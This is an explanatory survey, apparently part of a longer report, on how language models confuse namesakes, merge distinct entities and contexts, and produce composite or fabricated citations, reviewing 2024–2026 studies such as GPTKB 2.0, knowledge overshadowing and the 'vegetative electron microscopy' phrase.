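In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested more recent models on record linkage for people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in many languages and spellings. The model is given two mentions of a name and must answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous" depending on whether they refer to the same person.

Chen and Zhang tested models on 108 pairs of names. In half the pairs, both names referred to the same person. They compared the models' answers when given only the names with their answers when also given a short description of each person, drawn from historical sources. They wrote the descriptions so that none gave away the answer. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

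The four commercial models mostly declined to decide when given only the names, but made no false merges or splits when given the descriptions. Two of them were then right about all 108 pairs, and the other two were each right about 107 and called one ambiguous. Five pairs were different people with identical names, including two women called Oghul Qaimish. None of the models separated any of these pairs from names alone, but with descriptions, 24 of the 25 answers were right and the other was "ambiguous".

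Qwen3-8B did much worse. It never answered "ambiguous", and with the descriptions it made 13 errors, all false merges. It declared 67 pairs to be the same person, so its false-match rate was 13/67, or 19%. Surprisingly, none of the 13 involved identical or nearly identical names. In six cases it claimed without support that two different names were versions of the same name.

The names seem to have caused most of these errors. When Chen and Zhang removed the names and left only the descriptions, Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten of the 13 pairs. With the names included, its explanations for four of the 13 mentioned conflicting facts, such as different dates or places, but it still answered "same". Adding the names raised the average probability it gave to the right answer from 0.73 to 0.79, but made its probabilities less accurate overall because it was confident about some of its false merges.

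The commercial models' near-perfect scores may not generalise. Chen and Zhang included only pairs with good evidence on both sides, and they have not yet released the data for others to check. More importantly, their question indicates that there may be two people, unlike a request for a biography of Dick Hanley.

In another 2026 test, reported in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models had to decide which of two named scientists fitted a description. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, most model versions made no errors in 2,925 questions, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. When it included only their names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. The two scientists did not necessarily have similar names, so this is evidence that current models can compare two profiles, but only weak evidence about namesakes.

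Models can still go wrong when the documents point towards a merge. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used two of Anthropic's Claude models to look for duplicate authors in a database of transport research. Each of the 372 pairs of records shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Both models were highly confident that seven of the pairs were duplicates, but one was wrong. It joined Jeongheon Kim to Jaeik Kim, two researchers with clearly different given names who had worked with the same people. Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows that agreement between two models is a weak safeguard when the same clue misleads both.

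The most worrying recent result comes from a task in which the model wasn't asked whether two people were the same. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares three ways of using a model to answer questions about US company filings. In one, the model writes a query and a database runs it. In 60 attempts, this method produced all six of the study's confident falsehoods, and each treated different people with the same surname as one person. The study deliberately included surnames shared by at least two people in the filings, so six in 60 is not the error rate for ordinary business questions.

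### From test names to ordinary questions

The same problem affects all the rates from 2024, because every question in those tests involves a shared name. An overall rate would also depend on how often a search returns pages about two namesakes. If that happened in one search out of 20, and the model merged the namesakes in a fifth of those cases, 1% of all answers would contain such a merge. The one-in-20 figure is made up, and none of these studies measured the real one.

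Some choices in the design of the tests make merging more likely than it would be for a typical shared name. Lee and colleagues looked for pairs of passages that shared a run of four to nine words, so that the namesakes would be discussed in similar terms. Pham and colleagues favoured questions with many different answers.

Wikipedia, however, makes the task easier because each article is about one subject, and its title often identifies that subject. A web page about a private person may include little more than a name, and a page of court reports may mention dozens of people. Chiang and Lee expect models to have more trouble telling people apart on the open web, where the search tools in the lawsuits found their material. AmbigBio is limited to biographies, but AmbigDocs and the company filings show that the error also occurs outside them.

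The 2024 tests would also have missed most of the merges that reached the courts, including Keene's and the Munich publishers', because those merges combined people or companies with different names. Researchers who start from a list of shared names will never test such pairs. All 13 of Qwen3-8B's errors combined people with visibly different names, which suggests that tests should include them.

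## Are distinct things merged in what a model has learned?

When a model answers without any documents, it relies on what it learned in training. Large models seem to have learned separate facts about many people and things that share a name, and they can usually give the right facts if the question makes clear which one it is about. Some false merges therefore seem to arise when a model recalls facts rather than when it learns them. No published study seems to have measured how many do.

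### Names without identifiers

Unless developers add labels, training text doesn't show which website or book a passage came from, or which Ada Thornquist it is about. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) traces both false merges and false splits to this lack of stable identifiers.

The surrounding words identify the person more clearly in some sentences than in others. A sentence about Thornquist's survey of the Norwegian seabed gives a strong clue about which Thornquist is meant, but "Thornquist moved to Leeds in 1990" could be about either. Training on the Leeds sentence still makes the model more likely to predict "Leeds" after the name, and the change may carry over to passages about the geologist.

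Sometimes nothing in the text shows whether two descriptions are of one person or two. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on invented biographies that gave completely different details for the same name. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) added a second, contradictory biography for each of 1,000 invented people. Both studies treat this as conflicting knowledge, but the training text could have been exactly the same if the researchers had meant each pair of biographies to describe two people with the same name. Real text usually contains more clues, such as dates that don't fit into one lifetime.

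### Merging in storage and merging in recall

Suppose a model answers that the geologist Ada Thornquist was convicted of fraud, when the person convicted was another woman with the same name. The merge is in storage if training has tied the conviction to the geologist, so that the model mentions it even when the question describes her in detail. The merge is in recall if the model has learned whose conviction it was, but a question that gives only her name brings up facts about both women. Storage and recall are not separate parts of a model, so the distinction is based on behaviour, and if a clearer question removes the error, the error was in recall.

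Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, made a similar distinction for facts in general. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, which varied in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering immediately. When they could reason first, they still failed on 11% to 12%.

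Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, almost as many as from the most-read fifth (99.5%). But it could directly recall only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 85% from the most-read. Calderon and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions, so they did not measure merges, but their results make it plausible that a model has stored the facts about the less famous of two namesakes and still fails to produce them.

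### A knowledge base drawn from GPT-5.1

GPTKB 2.0 is the largest attempt to separate namesakes in a model's own knowledge. Hu and colleagues built it by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write down what it had learned. They stored each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich". Amalric is an actor and *Munich* is a 2005 film, but a program that matched names would confuse the film with the city.

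The process began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and spread outwards from the people, places and things in each answer:

1. GPT-5.1 receives an entity's name with a one-sentence description, and lists facts about it. The prompt suggests 25 to 50 or more for well-known subjects and as few as five for obscure ones.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the object of each triple is a named entity or only a value, such as a date.
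3. In the first round of disambiguation, software finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini sees the new triple and the five descriptions, and then picks a match, rejects all five or answers that it is unsure.
4. If it rejects all five, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, using the triple as a clue. For Amalric's triple, it describes a film.
5. In the second round, GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of up to five existing entities that have exactly the same name. If none matches, the entity joins the knowledge base, and the process can return to the first step with it.

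The second round helps with very common names. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", so a search by name alone could easily leave the right one out of the five candidates.

The run produced 38.4 million triples and about 1.6 million entities. Of these entities, 131,990 share their name with at least one other, and a program that treated entities with the same name as one would merge them into 41,275. GPT-5.1's output distinguished these entities well enough for the pipeline to separate them, so the figure is not a count of merges that GPT-5.1 made.

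Hu and colleagues also compared the two approaches in small knowledge bases about ancient Babylon, each limited to 2,700 entities. Even at this size, matching by name merged the city of Paris with the Trojan prince.

False splits were a bigger problem for simple name matching, which would have produced 2.3 million entities instead of 1.6 million, including 365 members of the Eurozone. Most of the 365 are presumably countries repeated under different names, since merging members would lower the count. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members, while the true number is 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of distinguishing countries from their governments.

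### How often the pipeline was wrong

People checked 100 examples of each of four kinds of decision. The first two rows of the table cover false merges, and the last two cover false splits.

| Decision | Wrong out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Link to an existing entity with the same name | 2 |
| Link to an existing entity with a different name | 9 |
| Keep two entities with the same name apart | 0 |
| Keep an entity apart from others with similar names | 5 |

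One of the false merges involved two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga. GPT-5.1 had listed an Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. She was his mother, who lived from 1493 to 1550. The pipeline linked her to the Eleonora Gonzaga who married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622. Dates would have ruled out the link, but the description of the empress included none.

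Links between different names were wrong more often. For example, the pipeline merged GSettings and dconf, two pieces of Linux software that work together, because it took one name as an alias of the other. As in James Keene's lawsuit, a search for shared names would not have found this error. Samples of 100 leave wide margins of error, but the two rates suggest that aliases need at least as much checking as namesakes.

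Hu and colleagues built a smaller knowledge base without the second round to see what that round contributed. Of 100 mentions that should have become new entities, it wrongly merged five into existing ones. This 5% is a share of mentions with no true match, so it can't be compared with the 2% and 9% above, which are shares of links. Dropping the second round also led to more false splits. In 22 of 100 cases where the pipeline should have linked a mention to an existing entity, the knowledge base already held duplicates of that entity.

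These results support the idea that some merges arise in recall. GPT-5.1 could supply different facts for the city of Munich and the film *Munich* when the prompt made clear which one was meant, so it can't have learned the two as one thing. If it then mixed them up when answering a vaguer question, the error would come from recall.

It is less clear how far this holds across the 1.6 million entities. GPT-5-mini was given descriptions and decided whether two entities were the same. Its task was therefore similar to Chen and Zhang's test with Mongol names, in which the better models also did very well, and its decisions are weak evidence of what GPT-5.1 had stored.

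The accuracy of the triples is more direct evidence. A human checker judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples to be true, 2% false and the rest in between. If GPT-5.1 often gave one entity the facts of another despite the description, more of the triples should have been false. But about 8% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 share a name, so the sample would include only about 16 triples about such entities if they appear in proportion.

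The audit of merges and splits could also miss namesakes that the model has completely merged in what it has learned. If GPT-5.1 had learned the two Thornquists as one woman, it would describe one woman, and the pipeline would have nothing to separate. GPTKB 2.0 therefore shows that the model has learned many namesakes separately, but not how many it has merged.

### Knowing both meanings and using the wrong one

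One way to locate a merge is to ask the same question with and without a clue to the intended meaning. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) did this with 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Disney. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

They first asked about each meaning explicitly, for example "fruit Apple" and "company Apple", and kept only names for which every model could say something sensible about both meanings. They also had each model group lists of these names by what the names had in common, which showed the meaning it preferred. All six models preferred the animal for names like Jaguar, but the company for names like Disney.

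The main test asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year or its colour. Sedova and colleagues recorded whether the model adopted the right meaning, regardless of whether the year or colour was correct. A second version of each question also stated the type, as in "the founding year of company Apple". The table gives the average share of answers that adopted the right meaning.

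| Meaning the question was about | Without the type | With the type |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model preferred | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Every model had described both meanings, so many of these errors look like failures of recall. Llama 3 is the clearest example. For the meaning it did not prefer, adding the type raised its accuracy from 86% to 100%, so it must have had some separate knowledge of that meaning.

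GPT-3.5's result is harder to explain, because the added word improved it for the other meaning only from 76% to 78%. The model may have needed a stronger clue, or its knowledge of the two meanings may have been less separate than the first test suggested. A model can say something sensible about both a fruit and a company while still assigning some facts to the wrong one.

A wrong answer is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the right one. In a follow-up, GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

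A model can choose the wrong meaning of a name without making a false merge. When asked for Amazon's gender, Mixtral, another of the six models, replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender. Sedova and colleagues meant the Amazon of Greek myth, but the answer did not give one Amazon a property of the other. A merge occurs when the answer presents a company's property as a person's. Sedova and colleagues saw this too. A common error was to give a company's founding date when asked for a date of birth. Their percentages cover both kinds of error, so they are not rates of false merging.

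Adding the type changed the answers, so the question's wording has a causal effect. Sedova and colleagues have only correlational evidence for why models prefer one meaning. The preferred meaning tended to have the more popular Wikipedia page, and they suspect that it also appears more often in training text, but they did not measure this. Fame seems to matter less in Chiang and Lee's test with supplied passages, where models that wrote about only one namesake chose the one with the most-read page about half the time.

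### Separation inside the model

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined whether a model's internal numbers distinguish between entities. As a model reads a passage, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Each list corresponds to a point in space, so if the model distinguishes the country of Georgia from the US state, its points for mentions of the country should lie close together and away from its points for the state.

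Sakata and colleagues gave five models about 165,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. The models were GPT-2, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama, all fairly small by current standards. The researchers averaged the points for each entity to find its centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre.

For an entity *e*, Class(*e*) is the set of mentions that really refer to it, and Cluster(*e*) is the set of mentions that lie nearest to its centre. The most common entity in that cluster is *ê*, which is normally *e* itself. Two measures then show how well the sets agree:

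$$\text{purity} = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(\hat{e})|}{|\text{Cluster}(e)|} \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(e)|}{|\text{Class}(e)|}$$

Suppose there are ten mentions of the geologist Ada Thornquist. Nine lie nearest to her centre, but so do two mentions of the bookkeeper. Purity is 9/11, or 82%, and inverse purity is 9/10, or 90%. A false merge lowers purity by adding other entities' mentions to the cluster, while a false split lowers inverse purity by placing some of the entity's own mentions elsewhere. Sakata and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either measure is low. In this example it is 0.86.

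For names that refer to more than one entity, the models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9. Most of the separation came from context. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer, where the two Georgias were mixed together, to 0.87 by the eighth of its 32 layers. For entities that go by several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8. Sakata and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of scores, because they grouped the data differently for each set.

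The scores may overstate the separation. Random points, which carry no information about any entity, scored 0.67 on the ambiguous names, because giving every mention its own random point can look like separation. FastText, an older method that gives a word the same numbers in every context, is a fairer comparison and scored 0.35.

Sakata and colleagues also used linear discriminant analysis to reduce each list to 20 numbers before measuring it. This technique normally uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. A high score after this step shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model relies on it when it answers.

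One experiment, by Sakata and colleagues, tested whether the model could use this information. They asked Llama 2 13B whether "X" referred to one entity or another, and replaced its internal numbers for "X" with those from a real mention. For example, they might insert the numbers for a mention of San Diego and offer San Diego and San Francisco as options. When the numbers came from an early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is causal evidence because changing the numbers changed the answers.

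The evidence that better separation leads to better answers is weak and only correlational. The correlation between an entity's separation score and the model's accuracy in this test was about 0.18, so separation would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The test also used the nearest entity in the model's space as the wrong option, whether or not it shared the right entity's name.

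All of these results come from names mentioned in full sentences, which help the model work out who or what each name refers to. The results are consistent with models being able to keep namesakes apart when they have context, but they don't show what a model does with a name on its own.

### When common facts displace rare ones

Frequency in the training text may explain why a model produces the wrong facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a common association displaces a rarer one. Suppose 100 passages say that the geologist Ada Thornquist worked in Norway, and one says that a bookkeeper of the same name worked in Leeds. A model might learn to predict "Norway" from the name and give too little weight to the occupation. It would then predict "Norway" for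 the bookkeeper too, although all 101 passages were true.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues compare how often the model gives the common answer to each question:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

If the model answers "Norway" 90% of the time for the geologist and 45% of the time for the bookkeeper, *R* is 45/90, or 50%. Dividing by the geologist's figure adjusts for this in case the model has not learned even the common answer perfectly.

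They began with OLMo, a model whose training text is public. When they asked it to name outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In this and similar cases, the condition that OLMo's answers failed to meet was rarer in its training text than the condition they met. This evidence is correlational, and common and rare subjects may differ in other ways.

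They next tested for a causal effect by setting the frequencies themselves. They further trained several models on invented facts, with 10 to 100 examples of the common kind for each rare one. The table shows *R* for questions about where an event took place.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
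| Pythia 410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

In every row, the error became more frequent as the imbalance grew. The same happened with questions about time and gender, and with questions that contained "not". The invented facts did not include namesakes, so applying the result to namesakes is an inference. It seems reasonable, because passages about two people with the same name also tend to differ in only a few words.

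### The proposed law and its limits

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, went on to propose a formula for the size of the effect. It has three parts:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

*P* is the ratio of common to rare examples. *L* is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, so it is 7 if one word out of seven distinguishes the rare question. *S* is the size of the model. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 would raise *R* as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

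Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models they trained from scratch on random sequences of tokens, varying one factor at a time. They then used it to predict the error rates of models given further training on ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the true value, so if the true rate were 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%.

The 2024 figures in the table above fit the law less consistently. If *R* grew with the logarithm of the ratio, the first and last figures for Llama 2 would imply 60% at 25:1 and 67% at 50:1, very close to what Zhang and colleagues measured. The first and last figures for GPT-J would imply 48% and 62%, but the measured rates were 40% and 52%. The law can't hold for every ratio, because *R* would eventually pass 100%.

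Surprisingly, larger models do worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding general patterns, and so are more likely to apply a common pattern where it doesn't belong. But in their 2024 tests on random sequences, size had a much smaller effect than frequency. Averaged over the four ratios, *R* was 77% for the smallest Pythia model and 82% for one more than 17 times as large. For the smallest model, raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 increased *R* from 47% to 96%.

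The effect of model size also depends on the stage of training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured overshadowing throughout the training of Pythia models of four sizes. It often rose to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero. In larger models it appeared sooner but also disappeared faster, so a larger model could show more overshadowing than a smaller one at one point in training and less at another. More training data slowed this decline.

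Their explanation is that common examples account for most of the model's errors at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, rare examples make up more of the remaining error, and training shifts to them. The timing of the errors fits this explanation, but that part of the evidence is correlational. Huang and colleagues suspect that large commercial models never finish the second stage for many rare facts because their training data are so large and varied. This remains a guess, since the models they studied had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

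Overshadowing could be a failure of storage or of recall. If training stops before the model has learned to use the distinguishing word, no question will produce the right answer. In other cases, the model seems to have stored the rare fact. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues changed how a Llama 2 model chose its words, without retraining it. Their method favoured words that became more probable when the overshadowed part of the question was present, and accuracy on one set of questions about time rose from 41% to 65%. Huang and colleagues recovered a right answer from a 410-million-parameter model by removing some of its internal connections. Neither method added facts, so the models must already have stored the rarer answers that the methods recovered.

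The evidence for large commercial models is only anecdotal, because outsiders can't count what is in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. This looks like a false merge of two papers with similar subjects. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when the question described the box at length. That fits the prediction about length, although a single pair of questions can't confirm it.

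A more recent paper, *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), reports that three models reliably took slightly misspelled names to mean the public figures they resembled, which suggests that fame still strongly influences how models interpret names. The models may be sensibly correcting the spelling, since most people who type such a name have probably made a mistake. The correction becomes a false merge when the unusual spelling is someone else's real name, as with Jeffery Battle, the veteran who sued Microsoft.

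## How do models merge contexts and claims?

Two pieces of text may be wrongly merged even when they contain no similar names, because they sit side by side on a page, concern the same subject or seem to belong to one argument. One well-traced example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers.

### A phrase from two columns

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, though scanning electron microscopy is. A Russian chemist who looks for signs of fraud in research noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and commented on it online in November 2022. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who does similar work, found a possible origin in a 1959 article. The article is printed in two columns, with "vegetative"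 in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would join them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the scanning error to two papers from the 1950s. They also found a second likely origin in Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two papers from Iran used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits this explanation.

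Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the 1950s papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that OpenAI had named as part of GPT-3's training data.

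The test is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it. GPT-3 was far larger than the earlier models, so it may have memorised more. Its training data could have included the Iranian papers as well as the bad scans. It is also unclear how many of the two dozen papers got the phrase from a model. Most of the papers Magazinov found first had authors from Iran, where the translation error would be enough to explain the phrase.

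Scanning software, not the models, merged the two columns, and the models copied the result. The Farsi error replaced one word with another, so it was not a merge. All of these errors produce the same phrase, so the phrase alone can't show which one occurred.

Removing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from future models would be difficult. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, and many developers don't disclose exactly what they train on. A filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete articles explaining that it is nonsense. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* adds that the researchers' method can only trace errors that somebody has already noticed.

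People can take a while to notice that a technical-sounding phrase is meaningless, because they find a meaning for it. Elsevier, which had published one of the papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy", at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the sample in that paper was cellulose made by bacteria, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

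### References assembled from several works

A composite reference combines details of different works into a citation to something that does not exist. It might have a real author, the title of someone else's paper and the journal of a third work. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a published paper, which credits David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The three are prominent in the field, but the title, conference and identifier belong to a real 2023 paper by other people.

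Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. Software and human checks narrowed these to 464 suspicious ones, 30 of which contained provably false details. All 30 came from papers published in 2025 or 2026. Seventeen combined a real title with false authors and sometimes a false year or venue, and the other 13 matched no known work.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 false references from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The company GPTZero had used its software to find them and had asked people to verify them. Ansari judged 66 to be total fabrications and 27 to be blends of real and false details. In one blend, the nine listed authors had published a paper together in 2020, but the title, volume and page numbers were wrong. Of the remaining seven, four had a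 working identifier that led to a different paper.

Those references had all passed peer review. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) instead examines 300 references taken directly from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. It reports errors in 165, including 85 that matched no existing publication. The other 80 therefore cited a real work incorrectly.

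| Where the references came from | False references | Some details right | No matching work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-education papers | 30 | 17 (57%) | 13 (43%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers | 100 | 27 (27%) | 66 (66%) |
| Three chatbots, on neurocritical care | 165 | 80 (48%) | 85 (52%) |

The percentages differ partly because the studies used different methods. Denny and colleagues drew almost half of their 464 candidates from references whose titles matched a paper in one publisher's library but whose authors did not, so they were likely to find real titles with false authors. They would have missed the same error in a paper from most other publishers. Ansari classified the NeurIPS references alone, and a second reader might have classified some of them differently.

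The middle column also does not count merges. One computing-education reference gives a real title but lists "Stuart MacNeil" as an author, apparently a garbled version of a well-known researcher's name rather than a name taken from another work. References with no matching work can also borrow real details. One made-up title, "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", appeared with the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of Denny's co-authors.

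Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, come closer to separating borrowed details from invented ones. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for complete references to 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and authors. They checked about 23,000 details, such as the year, journal and page numbers, and found that 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a real but wrong source. So a little over a third of the wholly wrong details were borrowed.

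That fraction is rough because another language model decided which details were borrowed, and a human checker agreed with its classifications about 80% of the time. Some of the borrowed details may not be false merges. A common mismatch was describing a published conference paper as a preprint, which may only mean that the model cited an earlier version. Others look more like confusion between related publications, such as *Physical Review A* in place of *Physical Review Letters*.

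Of 1,372 references with at least one error, only 14 had three or more details from a wrong source. Those 14 resemble a false match in record linkage, in which a program looks for one paper's record and returns another's. In 895 of the 1,372 references, only one or two details were wrong.

The largest audits do not separate composites from inventions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four collections of papers. They compared the share of titles they could not find with the share before language models were widely used, and estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025. Since they looked only for missing titles, they would not have counted the Weintrop reference, whose title is real.

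Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that some made-up titles are listed with real authors. The names listed with made-up titles were 22% less likely than those in ordinary references to match a researcher's profile. Those that did match belonged to people with 69% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which common associations displace rare ones, although Zhao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

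An audit in *The Lancet* has the opposite limitation. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to details that did not match and no major database contained its title. The audit found 4,046 such references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Because of these criteria, nearly all of them would have combined an unknown title with another work's identifier, so the audit can't show what share of all false references are composites. It also could not establish that a language model wrote each one, since paper mills and deliberate fraud can produce the same result.

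### Jokes and false connections

A statement can also lose its meaning when it moves from one genre to another. Google's AI once recommended putting glue on pizza, and the news site 404 Media traced the advice to a Reddit post. Freethink describes the post as a joke that the system presented as serious. Readers of the original could recognise the joke from its setting and tone, which the AI's answer left out.

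A model that repeats a single joke as advice has misread one source, which is not a merge. If it lists the joke alongside tips from real cooks, it has merged two genres, and the genuine tips make the joke look more credible.

A model can also join two true claims in a false way. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link is false. FActScore would probably split the sentence into its two facts, find support for each and give it 100%. Chiang and Lee's stricter measure, D-FActScore, would also miss the error, because each fact is true of the thing it describes. The score would fall to two out of three only if the splitting program also listed the causal claim as a separate fact.

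Nobody would believe the sentence about Mount Fuji, but other false connections are harder to spot. Suppose a firm's profits fell in 2023 and it appointed a new chief executive that December. A summary might state that profits fell because of the appointment. A reader who checked both facts would find good sources for them, but might not notice that the appointment came too late to have had much effect.

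In the sentence about profits, the model added a causal claim that neither source made, whereas in the earlier example of the two drug trials, the summary moved "effective" from one group of patients to another. The causal claim is, strictly speaking, an invention, even though everything around it is true. The name changes in Google's overview in the Munich case were a similar invention.

Chiang and Lee did not measure how often models make such connections, and wrote in 2024 that earlier work had not either. Counting them would require checking words such as "because", "therefore" and "despite" separately from the facts they join. This is harder than checking a birth date, since sources often do not establish causes.

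### When does "merge" explain an error?

One objection to such a wide range of examples is that almost any error contains something real, because a model forms every answer from patterns in its training text. One of Ansari's total fabrications credits John Smith and Jane Doe with a nonexistent article about avatars in a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. If a real journal were enough to make a reference a merge, many of the 66 total fabrications would be merges too, and "merge" would mean little more than "false reference".

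A match between part of a false answer and a real source is weak evidence that the model drew on that source. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied 176 references for reviews of mental-health research, and 35 were fabricated. It gave 33 of these a DOI, a permanent identifier for an article, and 21 of the DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. The model may have remembered those DOIs. But publishers often number their articles in sequence, so a made-up DOI can happen to belong to a real article that had no influence on the answer.

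Years are even less informative, because so many papers share them. Rao and Callison-Burch used a model to classify errors, including whether a wrong detail clearly came from a different paper. The model never classified a wrong year or issue number this way.

As with namesakes, calling an error a merge requires some sign that a particular other source influenced it. One such sign is a match too detailed to be a coincidence. Suppose a reference has the wrong year and the wrong first page, and both match another paper by the same author. If one paper in ten has that year, one in 500 starts on that page, and the two are independent, a given paper has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching both. The match would be strong evidence of a merge if there were already a reason to suspect that paper.

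It would be poor evidence if someone had searched a database until a match turned up. Among 5,000 unrelated papers, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{5000} \approx 63\%.$$

These figures are invented, but the problem affects any attempt to find the source of an error. None of the audits above estimates how many matches would occur by chance.

Several wrong details in a reference do not show whether a model merged sources or invented the details. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested their reference-checking program on 957 false references from rejected conference submissions. The ones it caught had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models invent several details at once, but a model that copied the authors and year from another paper would also produce multiple kinds of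 error. Their category for wrong identifiers also combines identifiers that belong to another paper with those that lead nowhere.

By this standard, even the best composite references are uncertain examples of merging. The nine authors in Ansari's example had published together, so their real paper probably influenced the reference. But the false title and page numbers have no known source, and the model may have made them up. In the Weintrop reference, most details come from one identifiable paper, but the names belong to three people who wrote nothing together that year. Calling it a merge describes the result but doesn't explain why the model produced those three names. The overviews about James Keene are a stronger case because Larry Hall was an obvious source for the false details.

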